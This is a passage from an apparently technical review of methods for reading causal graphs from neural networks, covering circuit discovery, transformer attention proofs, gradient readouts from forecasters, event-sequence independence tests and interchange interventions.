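Yin and colleagues' own method, CircuitLasso, returns to correlations but takes the order of the layers as given. It predicts each component's activations from those of earlier layers by linear regression with an L1 penalty. Because the order is fixed, differences in variance cannot reverse an arrow. Yin and colleagues do not appeal to the identifiability theorems and aim only to find which components depend on which.

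CircuitLasso was tested on 16 small transformers that other researchers had built to contain known circuits, with an average of 3.3 links each. The table compares it with two versions of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one activation with another. The row for an empty graph follows from the sizes of the circuits.

| Method | Average corrections needed | Average share of true links found |
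|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching, improved version | 2.2 | 49% |
| CircuitLasso | 2.3 | 40% |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.1 | 30% |
| Empty graph | 3.3 | 0% |

CircuitLasso performed nearly as well as the best intervention-based method and took a third of the time, measured over a slightly larger set of tasks. But both methods missed at least half of the links, even though most of the circuits had only two or three. The conditions were also favourable, since the networks were small and the correct circuits were known.

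### Graphs of the world behind the text

Even a perfectly recovered computational graph would follow the order of inference, which need not be the order of causes in the world. When Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to GPT-2 small, they found an arrow from an eating feature in layer 8 to a hunger-and-thirst feature in layer 9, and another from that feature to an eating feature in layer 10. People eat because they are hungry, but both arrows could be correct in the network, since a mention of either hunger or eating makes a mention of the other more likely. A third arrow connected hunger to words ending in "-self", probably because the two often appeared together in the study's sentences, such as "He said that himself was hungry."

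*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) has a language model choose concepts, rate texts on them and write altered versions of the texts. It then fits a graph, which may contain cycles, leading from the concepts to the model's prediction. The paper explicitly presents this as a graph of the model's reasoning, not of any process in the world. Because all the data comes from the model's outputs, such a graph is at best extractable.

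Other researchers have looked in hidden states for a graph of what the text describes. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a theorem which assumes that activations are a linear mixture of hidden concepts, and that these concepts influence one another at the same token and at later tokens. The concepts and their graph are then identifiable, up to the order and scale of the concepts, if the links are sparse, each concept has independent noise, and several further conditions hold.

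Song and colleagues applied the method to one layer of Pythia-160m, a small open model. They found a link from "appeals" to "affirmed" in legal text and another from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that follow them. But the theorem requires the mixture to be invertible, and most of their examples use 3,072 features, which no linear map could recover uniquely from the model's 768 activations at each token. They judged whether the links made sense but did not test them by intervention.

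The links across tokens can't be direct links in the computational graph either. While a transformer processes a fixed text, a layer's activations at one token can influence later tokens only in higher layers, not in the same layer. The arrow from "appeals" to "affirmed" probably reflects how courts write.

Chen, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, applied their algorithm, CREATOR, to the last hidden states of six language models, using texts whose structure they knew in advance. They had language models write news items, fairy tales and plain stories, each with a background, a condition and an ending. By common sense, the background affects the condition, and both affect the ending. CREATOR assumes that the three kinds of text share one causal graph but differ in the strengths of its arrows, and it uses these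 differences to recover the hidden variables.

CREATOR recovered 15 of the 18 expected arrows (three for each model), while an earlier algorithm recovered 8. This is better than chance, since a method that ordered the variables at random and drew an arrow between every pair would get 9 right on average. Of these studies, this one comes closest to finding a data-generating graph in hidden states. But all six models processed the same stories, so they aren't six independent tests, and Chen and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The study also doesn't establish how much the networks contributed. If the same analysis of simple word counts gave the same graph, the graph would already have been in the text, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model excludes that case.

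Board games offer a cleaner test because their rules are exact. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, studied transformers that other researchers had trained to predict moves in Othello and chess. They treat each move in a game as a variable and assume that the last layer's attention from one move to another, after rescaling, equals the total causal influence between them. They use these attention values to calculate correlations between the moves, then apply an algorithm related to PC that allows for hidden causes. Each attention head (one of several parallel units in the layer) gives a separate graph for each game.

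They then scored how clearly each attention pattern separates dependent moves from independent ones. On games of random legal moves, the models were more likely to choose a legal next move when this score was high. Switching off low-scoring heads also did less harm than switching off high-scoring ones. This second result comes from intervening on the network, and it suggests that the high-scoring heads matter for legal play. It doesn't show that their graphs are right, because more focused attention might raise both the score and the accuracy. In Othello, the rules determine which earlier moves made a later one possible, so researchers could check every arrow. Rohekar and colleagues illustrate this with a four-move opening, in which the recovered graph matches the moves that flipped the necessary discs.

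## Proofs that training writes a causal graph into a transformer's attention

Rohekar and colleagues had to assume that attention in their Othello and chess models reflected causal influence between moves. For some much simpler transformers, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* that gradient descent on a prediction task can encode the causal graph behind the data in the attention weights, even though no term in the loss involves a graph.

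### One hidden graph and many transition rules

The data are sequences of T tokens from a small alphabet. Each position is a variable, and a hidden DAG determines which earlier position each one depends on. In the main theorem, a position has at most one parent. The graph is the same for every sequence, but each sequence has its own randomly drawn transition rule, which gives the probability of each symbol given the parent's symbol. The last token is random, and the network has to predict what the rule would produce from it.

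The network can't estimate the rule properly without the graph, because the graph determines which pairs of tokens to count. In the sequence A B A A B A, if each token depends on the one before it, A leads to B twice and to A once, so a natural estimate for the next token is B with probability 2/3. If the only arrows run from position 1 to 2 and from position 3 to 4, A leads to B once and to A once, and the estimate falls to 1/2.

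Nichani and colleagues first trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer and no other components. Each layer appended its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, which makes the weights easier to read without limiting what the network can compute. In a run with 10 symbols and 20 positions, only three blocks of weights grew large. The block that held the scores for how strongly each position attends to each earlier one converged to the adjacency matrix of the hidden graph.

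The first layer of the trained network copies each token's parent to the token's own position. The second layer finds the tokens whose parents match the last token and averages them, which gives 2/3 in the example above. When the graph is a chain, this circuit is an induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current token and predicts whatever came after them.

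The theorem covers a reduced network that keeps only the two blocks of attention scores and fixes all the other weights. Training has two stages, one for each layer, and uses the average loss over unlimited data. After training, every position with a parent puts nearly all its attention on that parent, and the remainder shrinks at least as fast as 1/T, where T is the sequence length. Positions without a parent spread their attention almost evenly. For long sequences, the loss comes close to its lowest possible value.

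A second theorem shows that the trained network can handle transition rules unlike those it was trained on, provided no transition is too improbable. The network could not adapt to a new graph, because the first layer's attention in the reduced network depends only on position.

### Why the gradient favours the true parent

The proof uses the χ² mutual information, a measure of how much two variables reveal about each other:

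I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y)² / (P(x)P(y)) − 1

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and the result is zero when the variables are independent. Take a chain of 0s and 1s in which each token copies the previous one with probability 0.9 and flips it otherwise, so that neighbours have a correlation of 0.8. Each of the two matching pairs has probability 0.45 and each mismatched pair 0.05, so the mutual information is

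2 × 0.45²/0.25 + 2 × 0.05²/0.25 − 1 = 0.64

This mutual information equals the square of the correlation whenever both variables are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two steps apart, the correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the mutual information is about 0.41.

The drop illustrates the data processing inequality, the rule that passing information through an intermediate variable can't increase it. In the hidden graph, any other earlier position is connected to a token only through the token's parent. So no other earlier position can share more information with the token than the parent does, and under the theorem's assumptions the parent shares strictly more.

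Nichani and colleagues show that the gradient for position i's attention to position j depends, up to a small error, on

g(i, j) = E[Σ π(s′|s) P(sⱼ = s, sᵢ = s′) / μ(s′)] − 1

where π is the transition rule, μ gives the long-run frequency of each symbol, and E averages over the rules. When j is the true parent, g is exactly the χ² mutual information. For any other earlier position, g is at most the average of two mutual informations, the one between i and its parent and the one between i and j. Since the parent's is larger, the parent gets the largest g.

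Each training step changes the score for j in proportion to aⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ), where aⱼ is the attention j already receives and ḡ is the average of g weighted by attention. Attention starts out equal, so the parent's score rises fastest. The parent then gets more attention, which keeps its score ahead until the parent has nearly all the attention. For a position without a parent, g is zero everywhere, so the attention stays even.

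The table works this out for the binary chain. A position can also attend to itself, so the first row matters too.

| Position receiving attention | Mutual information | g if every sequence mostly copies | g if half mostly copy and half mostly flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token itself | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| One step back (parent) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Two steps back | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Three steps back | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

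If every sequence followed the copying rule, the parent would score higher than every other earlier position but lower than the token itself. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that, averaged across all sequences, no symbol makes any particular successor more likely. A mixture of copying and flipping rules meets this requirement, and the parent then scores highest. The network therefore learns the graph partly because the training data contains a variety of rules.

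### Where the arrows get their direction

Mutual information is symmetric, so it can show that two positions are related but not which one is the cause. The direction comes from causal masking, which lets a position attend only to itself and earlier positions, and from the task's design, which places every parent before its child.

The Chow–Liu algorithm, from 1968, builds a tree by linking the variables that share the most information. Nichani and colleagues note that choosing the earlier position that shares the most mutual information with the current one is a special case of this algorithm, with the order of the variables known in advance. The attention mask supplies that order, so training needs no acyclicity constraint like the one in NOTEARS.

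Attention gives the correct causal arrows only if causes come before effects in the text. The binary chain has the same distribution in both directions, so a process that generated each token from the one to its right would produce statistically identical data. Training would still make each position attend to its left, so every arrow in the recovered graph would be reversed. Ordinary prose often puts effects before causes, as in "the ground was wet because it had rained."

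### Several parents

When tokens have several parents, a transformer can use a separate attention head for each parent. Nichani and colleagues construct such a network by hand, and in their experiments with two or three parents per token, trained transformers learned the same arrangement. But they do not prove that training produces it. Because the heads' roles are interchangeable, a proof would have to explain how the heads come to specialise.

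Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, prove a result for parents at fixed distances, such as one and two steps back. They give each head an initial preference for a different distance and train the parts of the network one after another. The trained network relies on the set of positions that maximises a modified χ² mutual information, which penalises larger sets because long combinations of tokens rarely recur in a prompt. It may therefore ignore a true parent that carries little information, so an overseer who read the graph from this network could miss a weak cause even though training had converged as proved.

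*Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* covers graphs in which a node's parents can be at any earlier positions. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that if all the heads maximise ordinary mutual information, they all converge on the same parent, so they give each head its own objective, based on the transition probabilities from one particular parent to the child. They prove that with one version of this objective, the attention converges to the full adjacency matrix.

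This result is weaker evidence about what prediction teaches a network, because the network isn't trained to predict anything. Its objective is the sum of the attention weights, each multiplied by an information score estimated beforehand. Gradient ascent only has to find the largest score for each head and position, so the scores already contain the graph before the transformer is trained. The method resembles the differentiable DAG learners, where the search for a graph is also built into the objective.

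### Graphs that change from one prompt to the next

In all these tasks the graph stays fixed, so the network can store it in its weights. Two later studies instead fix the transition rule and vary the graph, so the network has to infer the graph from its prompt.

In *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025), only the distance between a token and its parent varies between sequences. Each sequence uses one distance from a short list, such as one, two or three steps. The paper constructs a three-layer transformer for this task. The first layer scores how well each distance explains each token, the second combines the scores over the sequence, and the third copies the token at the highest-scoring distance. Trained three-layer networks predicted about as well as a maximum-likelihood method and had attention patterns similar to those of the constructed transformer, while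 two-layer attention-only networks failed.

The construction doesn't compute likelihoods exactly. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that its scores favour the right distance in special cases, such as when there are only two candidates, and support the general claim with experiments. They found that trained networks could do better than a hand-built network of the same size when the second layer had fewer heads than the construction calls for. Even in this toy task, the trained second layer packed information into its heads in a way they could not interpret.

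In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw each position's parent at random from the positions before it. A prompt contains several example sequences that share one graph, followed by a new sequence to predict. The ideal method is Bayesian model averaging, which weights each possible parent by its probability given the examples.

Suppose that position 3 depends on either position 1 or position 2, with equal prior probability, and again copies its parent with probability 0.9. In ten examples, position 3 matches position 2 nine times and position 1 eight times. The likelihoods are 0.9⁹ × 0.1 and 0.9⁸ × 0.1², a ratio of nine to one, so position 2 is the parent with probability 0.9. Bayesian model averaging would weight the prediction from position 2 by 0.9 and the prediction from position 1 by 0.1.

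Wei and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can do this calculation. The first layer uses one head per example to gather the tokens at the same position in all the examples. The second layer adds up the log-probabilities for each candidate parent, and attention's softmax turns the totals into exactly the right weights. In the earlier example, the attention to position 2 would be 0.9. These weights reflect uncertainty about the graph, unlike the attention in the fixed-graph networks, and they concentrate on the true parent as the number of examples grows.

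Trained networks came close to this ideal. Their error in selecting parents fell towards that of exact Bayesian averaging, and the learned weights nearly matched the logarithms of the true transition probabilities, apart from shifts that don't affect the attention. More standard transformers, with feed-forward layers, developed the same attention patterns. However, Wei and colleagues prove only that the gradient at the start of training favours the true parent, not that training converges to the Bayesian solution.

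The exact match also fails for continuous data. When each token is a list of numbers, equal to a rotated and shrunken copy of its parent plus Gaussian noise, the correct score for a candidate parent includes the candidate's squared length. Attention in the constructed network can only multiply the candidate by the child, so no choice of weights produces the squared length. This limit applies to networks restricted as Wei and colleagues require, and larger architectures may avoid it. The trained network did about as well as exact averaging with close to 20 examples, but noticeably worse with only a few.

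### Attention that matches the graph by design

Mohammadpour and Franke criticize tasks, including that of Nichani and colleagues, that make attention match the data-generating graph by design. They describe this task slightly too narrowly, saying that each parent lies a fixed number of steps back, while the theorem allows it to be at any earlier position. But their objection doesn't depend on this detail, because the variables in the hidden graph are the positions in the text. A network that compares each token with its parent therefore has to use attention to move information along the arrows of the graph.

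Even with this objection, the theorem is nontrivial, because it had to be proved that gradient descent finds the useful routing. Training doesn't always do so, as the collapsed heads and the failed two-layer networks show. Within its setting, the theorem also establishes more than a probe could. The network encodes the graph, which can be read from one block of weights, and uses it, since the second layer relies on the copies that the first layer made.

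The objection does undermine any attempt to extend results from these networks to language models. Letting the graph vary, as Wei and colleagues do, doesn't answer the objection, because every cause is still a visible token and the network only has to find its position. Mohammadpour and Franke argue that the next word in natural language may depend on hidden variables, for which earlier words give only indirect evidence. Rain may be the third word of one sentence and the twelfth of another, or the text may never mention it. If a report gives the river level and then umbrella sales but never mentions rain, a rule that links each token to the earlier one with the most mutual information will draw a false arrow from the river level to umbrella sales.

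The convergence proofs for next-token prediction therefore apply only to small networks trained in stages, on artificial sequences where every variable is visible and each position's parents never change. Time-series forecasting meets some of these conditions more naturally, since each variable keeps its own place in the input and the past comes before the future. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) looks for causal links in trained forecasting networks, using their gradients instead of their attention.

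## Reading causal links from a trained forecaster's sensitivities

Suppose a network forecasts tomorrow's river level from sunshine, dam releases, and today's and yesterday's rainfall. If changing the rainfall input changes the forecast but changing the sunshine input doesn't, this may suggest, but does not prove, that rain affects the river and sunshine doesn't.

In 1969, the economist Clive Granger defined what is now called Granger causation: one series Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the rest of the recorded past allows. This can be true even if changing the first series would not affect the second. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Xinyue Wang, Stephen Wang and Biwei Huang (2026) prove that Granger causation and actual causation are the same under certain assumptions. They also recover causal graphs from transformers trained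 only to forecast.

### The score-gradient theorem

The theorem concerns several series recorded at regular intervals. The current value of each series depends on its parents (some earlier values of the recorded series), on independent noise, and possibly on unrecorded processes. Let y be the current value of the target and x an earlier value that might be a parent. Then x is a parent exactly when

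H = E[(∂ log p(y | past) / ∂x)²] > 0

Here p(y | past) is the true probability density of y given every recorded value in a fixed window of time, and E averages over the data. The derivative measures how strongly the distribution of y responds to a small change in x while the other past values stay the same. Wang, Wang and Huang call H the score gradient energy. Besides some smoothness conditions, they make four assumptions:

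- Once we know the target's parents, any unrecorded influences on it are independent of the other past values. This is weaker than causal sufficiency, because it allows some hidden causes.
- Every cause acts at least one time step before its effect.
- The window reaches back far enough to include every parent.
- The distribution is faithful to the graph.

If x is not a parent of y, x adds no information about y once we know the parents, so the density doesn't change with x and the derivative is zero everywhere. If x is a parent, faithfulness implies that y depends on x given the rest of the past. The density must then change with x somewhere, so H is positive.

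The linear case is easy to work out. Let today's river level be y = ax + ε, where x is yesterday's rainfall and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². Then

log p = −(y − ax)²/(2σ²) + constant

and its derivative with respect to x is a(y − ax)/σ², or aε/σ². The average of ε² is σ², so H = a²σ²/σ⁴ = a²/σ². With a = 1 and σ² = 1, H is 1. It falls to zero only if a does. For a curved mechanism with the same kind of noise, the average squared slope of the curve replaces a².

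Faithfulness is easier to satisfy here than it was for PC. Suppose rain raises the river two days later, and the dam's operators cut the next day's releases just enough to offset the rise. Rain and river level are then uncorrelated, the kind of cancellation that caused PC's error. But a forecaster that also takes the releases as input has to use both, provided the releases also vary for other reasons.

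### From a gradient to a graph

Researchers never have the true density, so they use a trained network's forecasts in its place. Wang, Wang and Huang measure the network's sensitivities by layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a forecast among the inputs by passing shares of it back through the layers. In their version, an input's relevance is its value multiplied by a modified gradient of the forecast, which is less noisy than the ordinary gradient. They average the absolute relevance of each input over many examples. For a weighted sum of standardised Gaussian inputs, this average is about 0.8|a| for an input with weight a, which ranks the inputs for a given target in the same order as a²/σ².

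Estimated scores are never exactly zero, so the method needs a rule for choosing which links to keep. In the main experiments, it keeps the k highest-scoring inputs for each target. With ten series and a window of five steps, each target has 50 candidate parents. The simulated graphs have about three parents per target, and k is set to match in the main comparisons.

The experiments test a narrower claim than the one in the theorem. The networks minimised squared error, so they learned to forecast only the average of y. If a parent changes how much the river's level varies but not its average, H is positive, but the gradient of the forecast is zero.

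The table compares the readout with four other methods by F1, a score that combines precision (the share of reported links that are real) and recall (the share of real links that are reported). A perfect graph scores 1. VAR-LiNGAM and PCMCI are time-series versions of LiNGAM and PC, respectively. In the last column, ten series follow five different graphs in turn over a million time steps.

| Method | 10 series, linear | 100 series, linear | 100 series, nonlinear | Five changing graphs, linear |
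|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with relevance scores | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PCMCI | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Multivariate Granger test | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.06 | Timed out |

The transformer does no better than the best linear methods on linear data. It outperforms them when the equations are nonlinear or the graph changes, but the graphs recovered from it are then far from correct. With ten changing graphs, its F1 falls to 0.25 even with a million steps.

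Part of the transformer's lead over PCMCI may come from the choice of k, the number of parents its readout keeps for each target. That number was set to three based on knowledge of the simulator, and PCMCI had no such limit. On 100 linear series, PCMCI found every true link, but only a tenth of the links it reported were real. Limiting it to three parents per target would have removed most of the false ones.

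Wang, Wang and Huang also tried reading the graph from attention, which worked much better in one-layer transformers than in deep ones, where attention revealed little about the graph. After the first layer, each position in the residual stream contains information from several inputs, so a later layer that attends to the rainfall position may pick up information about the dam. A gradient accounts for every route from an input to the forecast, including those that bypass attention.

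### Why the forecaster need not be a transformer

The theorem concerns the conditional distribution p(y | past) and doesn't mention transformers, despite the paper's title. Any model that fits this distribution and its slopes closely enough would give the same graph. The experiments support this, since a simple convolutional network performed about as well as the deep transformer in many of the simulations. On CausalTime, a benchmark built from real air-quality, traffic and medical data, a two-layer network without attention beat a small transformer on air quality (0.91 against 0.87) and medical data (0.87 against 0.72) but did worse on traffic (0.63 against 0.70). These scores are AUROC, the chance that a real link scores higher than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The training objective for this test also included a penalty that encouraged sparse gradients, so the networks weren't trained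 purely to predict.

The network's inputs are all past values, so every arrow runs from an earlier value to a later one. Time order is a sounder guide to direction than word order in a text, but its reliability depends on how often the variables are measured. If rain raises the river within hours but the records are daily, the second assumption fails, and omitting the same-day link can create false links from earlier days.

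Accurate forecasts don't guarantee accurate slopes either. Adding a ripple of 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a forecast changes it by at most 0.01, but changes its slope by up to 10. Training seldom produces anything so extreme, but a low prediction error is still not enough to show that the theorem applies to a particular network. Chronos-2, a large forecasting model pretrained on many other time series, forecast three linear datasets fairly well without further training, but the graphs from its gradients were noticeably worse than its forecasts. Fine-tuning improved both the forecasts and the graphs.

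The theorem shows that the graph is extractable in the sense used earlier. An overseer could compute it from the outputs by changing one input at a time, without looking at the activations. Wang, Wang and Huang did something close to this when they shifted each input by one standard deviation and found that the changes in the forecasts were strongly correlated with the relevance scores. This confirms that the scores describe the network's behaviour, but leaves open whether the graph is encoded anywhere in the activations, since an ordinary regression with one coefficient per input would pass the same test.

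### Umbrella sales and the river

Hidden causes do more damage. Suppose that rain raises umbrella sales on the same day and the river level on the next, and that the data record only sales and river level:

Sales today = rain today + U₁

River tomorrow = rain today + U₂

Rain and both noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and rain is independent from day to day. Umbrella sales and the next day's river level each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. The best forecast of tomorrow's river level is therefore half of today's sales, with an error variance of 1.5. The score gradient energy is 0.5²/1.5, or about 0.17, so the readout contains an arrow from sales to river level, even though changing umbrella sales would not change the river level.

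More data or a better network would not help, because the same recorded distribution would arise if sales really did raise the river, with a coefficient of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1.5. The ideal forecaster is the same in both cases, so no readout from it can distinguish them. The first assumption of the theorem excludes the umbrella case, because the hidden rain is related to sales, which are not a parent of the river. The assumption would hold if rain affected both series on the same day, because yesterday's sales would then carry no information about today's rain.

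Wang, Wang and Huang report that their method's average F1 falls from 0.95 with no hidden variables to 0.86, 0.80 and 0.60 with 3, 5 and 10. They attribute the decline to false links that the hidden variables create, but a simpler cause may be that the readout always reports 30 links, three for each of the ten targets. It finds every true link in all four settings (recall is 1.00). With ten hidden variables, however, only about 13 true links remain among the recorded series, so about 17 of the 30 must be false whatever the network has learned. That matches the reported average of 16.7 errors. DYNOTEARS, which can return fewer links, returned no false ones and scored 0.93.

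We can therefore learn little from this experiment about how badly hidden causes distort the causal links read from the gradients. The umbrella example shows that they can distort them, and by how much in a simple case. To correct for hidden causes, the paper suggests passing the transformer's graph to a version of PCMCI designed to handle them, which raised accuracy considerably in its simulations.

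### Input clamping and model-implied influence

In *Causal-INSIGHT*, Redden, Wang and Li (2026) use a similar method but make a more modest claim. They freeze a trained forecaster, set one series to an extreme value (usually its maximum) at a single time step, and record how the forecasts for all the series change. The largest change gives the strength of a link, and its timing gives the delay. They describe the result as "model-implied" influence and say that it identifies the causal graph of the data only under further assumptions, such as causal sufficiency and faithfulness.

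In the umbrella example, clamping sales one unit higher would raise the forecast river level by half a unit. This correctly describes the forecaster, and it would be useful to an overseer who wanted to know which inputs a flood-warning system relied on. It would be wrong only if someone took it to describe how sales affect the river itself.

To decide how many links to keep, Redden and colleagues hide from the forecaster all inputs except a target's proposed parents. They score each graph by

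Σ [n log(MSE) + 0.4 k log(n)]

where the sum runs over the targets, n is the number of predictions, MSE is the mean squared error with only those parents visible, and k is now the number of parents. A lower score is better, so an extra link has to improve the forecasts enough to justify its cost. Unlike a fixed number of parents per target, this rule requires no knowledge of the true graph. On 28 simulated brain-scan datasets, the chosen graphs reached on average 91% of the best F1 available at any number of links.

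They also applied their method to CausalFormer, a transformer that other researchers designed for causal discovery, with its own readout. Clamping barely improved the choice of links, with a median gain in F1 of 0.014 that was not statistically significant. It improved the identification of delays much more, raising the share that were correct by a median of 0.30.

Their best F1 on Lorenz-96, a simulated system loosely modelled on the atmosphere, was 0.73. Each of its ten variables depends on itself and three others, so a graph with every possible link would score 0.57. Randomly shuffling the recorded changes did relatively little harm on this benchmark but much more on the larger brain-scan datasets. A moderately good score on Lorenz-96 is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the links.

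### Independence tests on event sequences

Many records consist of events, such as the fault codes that a car logs before it breaks down. An autoregressive model can learn to predict the next code just as a language model predicts the next word. Math and Lienhart (2026), in *TRACE*, use such a model to run the conditional independence tests on which PC relies. For two events in a sequence, they estimate the conditional mutual information

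I = E[KL(P(later event | earlier event, history) ‖ P(later event | history))]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are the same. The graph gets an arrow from an earlier event to a later one if knowing that the earlier event occurred changes the probability of the later one, given what came before.

Intermediate events complicate the test, since a fire may trigger an alarm only by producing smoke. TRACE tests for a direct link by replacing the events between the fire and the alarm with random ones and checking whether the fire still changes the alarm's probability. Math and Lienhart call this a simulated intervention, but it changes only the model's input text. The random replacements also create sequences unlike those in the training data, where the model's probabilities may be poor even if its ordinary predictions are excellent.

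In simulations with 1,000 types of event, TRACE reached an F1 of 0.91. A method that used the same model but measured only changes in the probability of the observed event scored 0.69, and multiplying inputs by gradients scored 0.67. Attention scored 0.50, though it came from a separately trained model. The gradient result doesn't contradict the score-gradient theorem, because the theorem is about continuous quantities and event types such as fault codes are discrete.

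Math and Lienhart also prove a bound on the error in I that goes to zero with ε, the model's excess loss over a perfect predictor. For their main test they report an ε of 0.05, which gives a bound of about 1.14. The mutual information between two yes-or-no events can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, so the theorem guarantees nothing about that test. The test's threshold for drawing an arrow was 0.00003, and a bound that small would require an ε of about two trillionths. The simulations show that the method can work with much worse models. When the predictor was less accurate, TRACE mostly missed true links and seldom added false ones.

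*SEQ2CAUSE* (Math, 2026) extends the method to links between events and outcomes, such as a particular breakdown, and to graphs for a whole population of sequences. Small errors add up when the method pools evidence over thousands of sequences. In a simulated population graph, correcting for this raised the share of real links among those the method reported from 4% to 82%. The corrected method found 55% of the true links.

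Math also tested the method on real vehicle logs with 29,100 event types and 474 failure types. Measured against causes listed by experts, the graphs for single vehicles had a precision of 58% and a recall of 36%. Pooling the vehicles raised these to 69% and 48%. The experts' lists were incomplete, so the true precision may be higher. But the method assumes there are no hidden common causes, which seems doubtful for a car. If a weak battery that logs no code triggered a camera fault and then a radar fault, the method would draw an arrow from camera to radar.

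It is also unclear whether the headline score came from a linear or nonlinear simulation. The first version of the TRACE paper calls the simulated equations linear. Math reports the same figures but calls the equations nonlinear, and so does *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, Math and Lienhart's later version of the TRACE paper.

According to Math, "Every frontier-scale next-token checkpoint is, for free, a causal discovery engine." For language models, this claim goes well beyond the evidence. The method treats each token as an event and assumes that earlier tokens can cause later ones but never the reverse. The tokens in a vehicle log are events in the order they happened, but the tokens in prose are words, whose order need not be causal.

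### Attention and legal moves in board games

The Othello and chess study by Rohekar and colleagues also runs independence tests with a trained predictor. Its assumption that rescaled attention equals total causal influence can be written as

D⁻¹A = (I − G)⁻¹ = I + G + G² + …

where A is the matrix of attention weights, D contains its diagonal, and G contains the strengths of the causal arrows between moves. The powers of G add up the effects along paths of every length. If move 1 affects move 2 with strength 0.5, and move 2 affects move 3 with strength 0.5, then move 1 has a total effect of 0.25 on move 3. Attention would link moves 1 and 3 even though there is no direct arrow between them. A test that holds move 2 fixed removes the extra link.

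In Othello, Rohekar and colleagues compared their score for the clarity of the attention pattern before legal and illegal moves by the model. With raw attention alone, the difference was statistically significant at only one of the game lengths tested. With the full set of conditional tests, it was significant for games of 15 to 22 moves.

This suggests that attention contains information about the structure of the game, but the equation above relies on the strong assumption that each position in the last layer still represents a single move. By then, earlier layers have mixed the moves together, and Wang, Wang and Huang say this is why attention fails in their deep forecasters. Neither study shows whether the same problem affects the game models.

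### Five controls for a causal readout

Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, first found a result that seemed to favour such readouts. They trained Mamba, a sequence model without attention, to predict the next step of a time series. Multiplying its output weights by its input weights gave a matrix, |W_out W_in|, that closely matched the true graph in simulations. Adding data from interventions appeared to improve the match. They then tested this finding with five controls, using AUROC.

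| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace Mamba with a linear network | The linear network did as well or better on all six simulated datasets |
| Compare with Lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty | Lasso scored 0.98 and the network 0.73 on simulated processes with 20 variables |
| Compare with classical causal methods on Lorenz-96 | PCMCI scored 0.986 and Mamba 0.722 |
| Match the amount of data, and use standard interventions | About 60% of the gain from interventions came from having more rows, and the rest disappeared when they held variables at constant values |
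| Run the same test on pairwise Granger causality | With 30 variables, the older method gained 0.095, more than the network did |

The original "interventions" replaced a variable with fresh random noise at every step. Lade and colleagues think the gain that remained under this scheme shows only that some methods handle corrupted data better than others. They had earlier repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds and obtained p-values below 0.00001, but the extra seeds made the estimate more precise without removing the confound.

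These results don't refute the score-gradient theorem, because they use a different readout. W_out W_in is the gradient of the forecast in a linear network, but in Mamba it leaves out everything between the first and last sets of weights, so a poor score may be due to the readout rather than to what the network learned. The network also forecast worse than the best regression in all 48 runs of one comparison, and the theorem requires a model that fits the data well.

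The controls are still the right ones for gradient readouts, and Wang, Wang and Huang ran some of them. They also found that simpler networks often do as well as the transformer, and that a classical linear method matches it on linear data. Their results on nonlinear equations and changing graphs are better evidence that a flexible forecaster helps. A fairer comparison would give every method the same information about the number of parents.

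Lade and colleagues also found that the choice of reference graph can determine which method ranks first. Their climate data included an El Niño temperature index and the Southern Oscillation Index, which measure the same physical signal with opposite signs. When they counted these two as causes of each other, as many published lists do, pairwise Granger causality ranked first of six methods with a score of 0.819. When they removed the two links, it ranked last with 0.605, and Mamba moved from fourth to first. That left only three links in the reference graph, too few to show that either method had identified causes.

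## Decoding and changing a causal model inside a network

Reading causal links from a forecaster's gradients involves changing only its inputs, so it can show at most that a graph can be extracted. A stronger test is to change the activations inside the network. The researcher proposes a causal model that the network might contain, looks for the activations that encode each of its variables, changes those activations, and checks whether the outputs change as the causal model predicts. If they do, the network encodes those variables and uses them.

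### Swapping a value between two runs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates the test with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y at some location and then adds z. An interchange intervention tests this by running the network on a base input and replacing the activations at that location with those from a second input, the source. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the swap changes S from 3 to 9 in the causal model and leaves z at 3, so the network should output 12. The table gives the output if the location holds S and for three other things it might hold.

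| What the location holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y, as hypothesised | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| x only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The full sum x + y + z | 15 |
| x + y, but no later layer reads it | 6 |

A probe could not distinguish the first row from the last, because it would decode x + y equally well in both cases.

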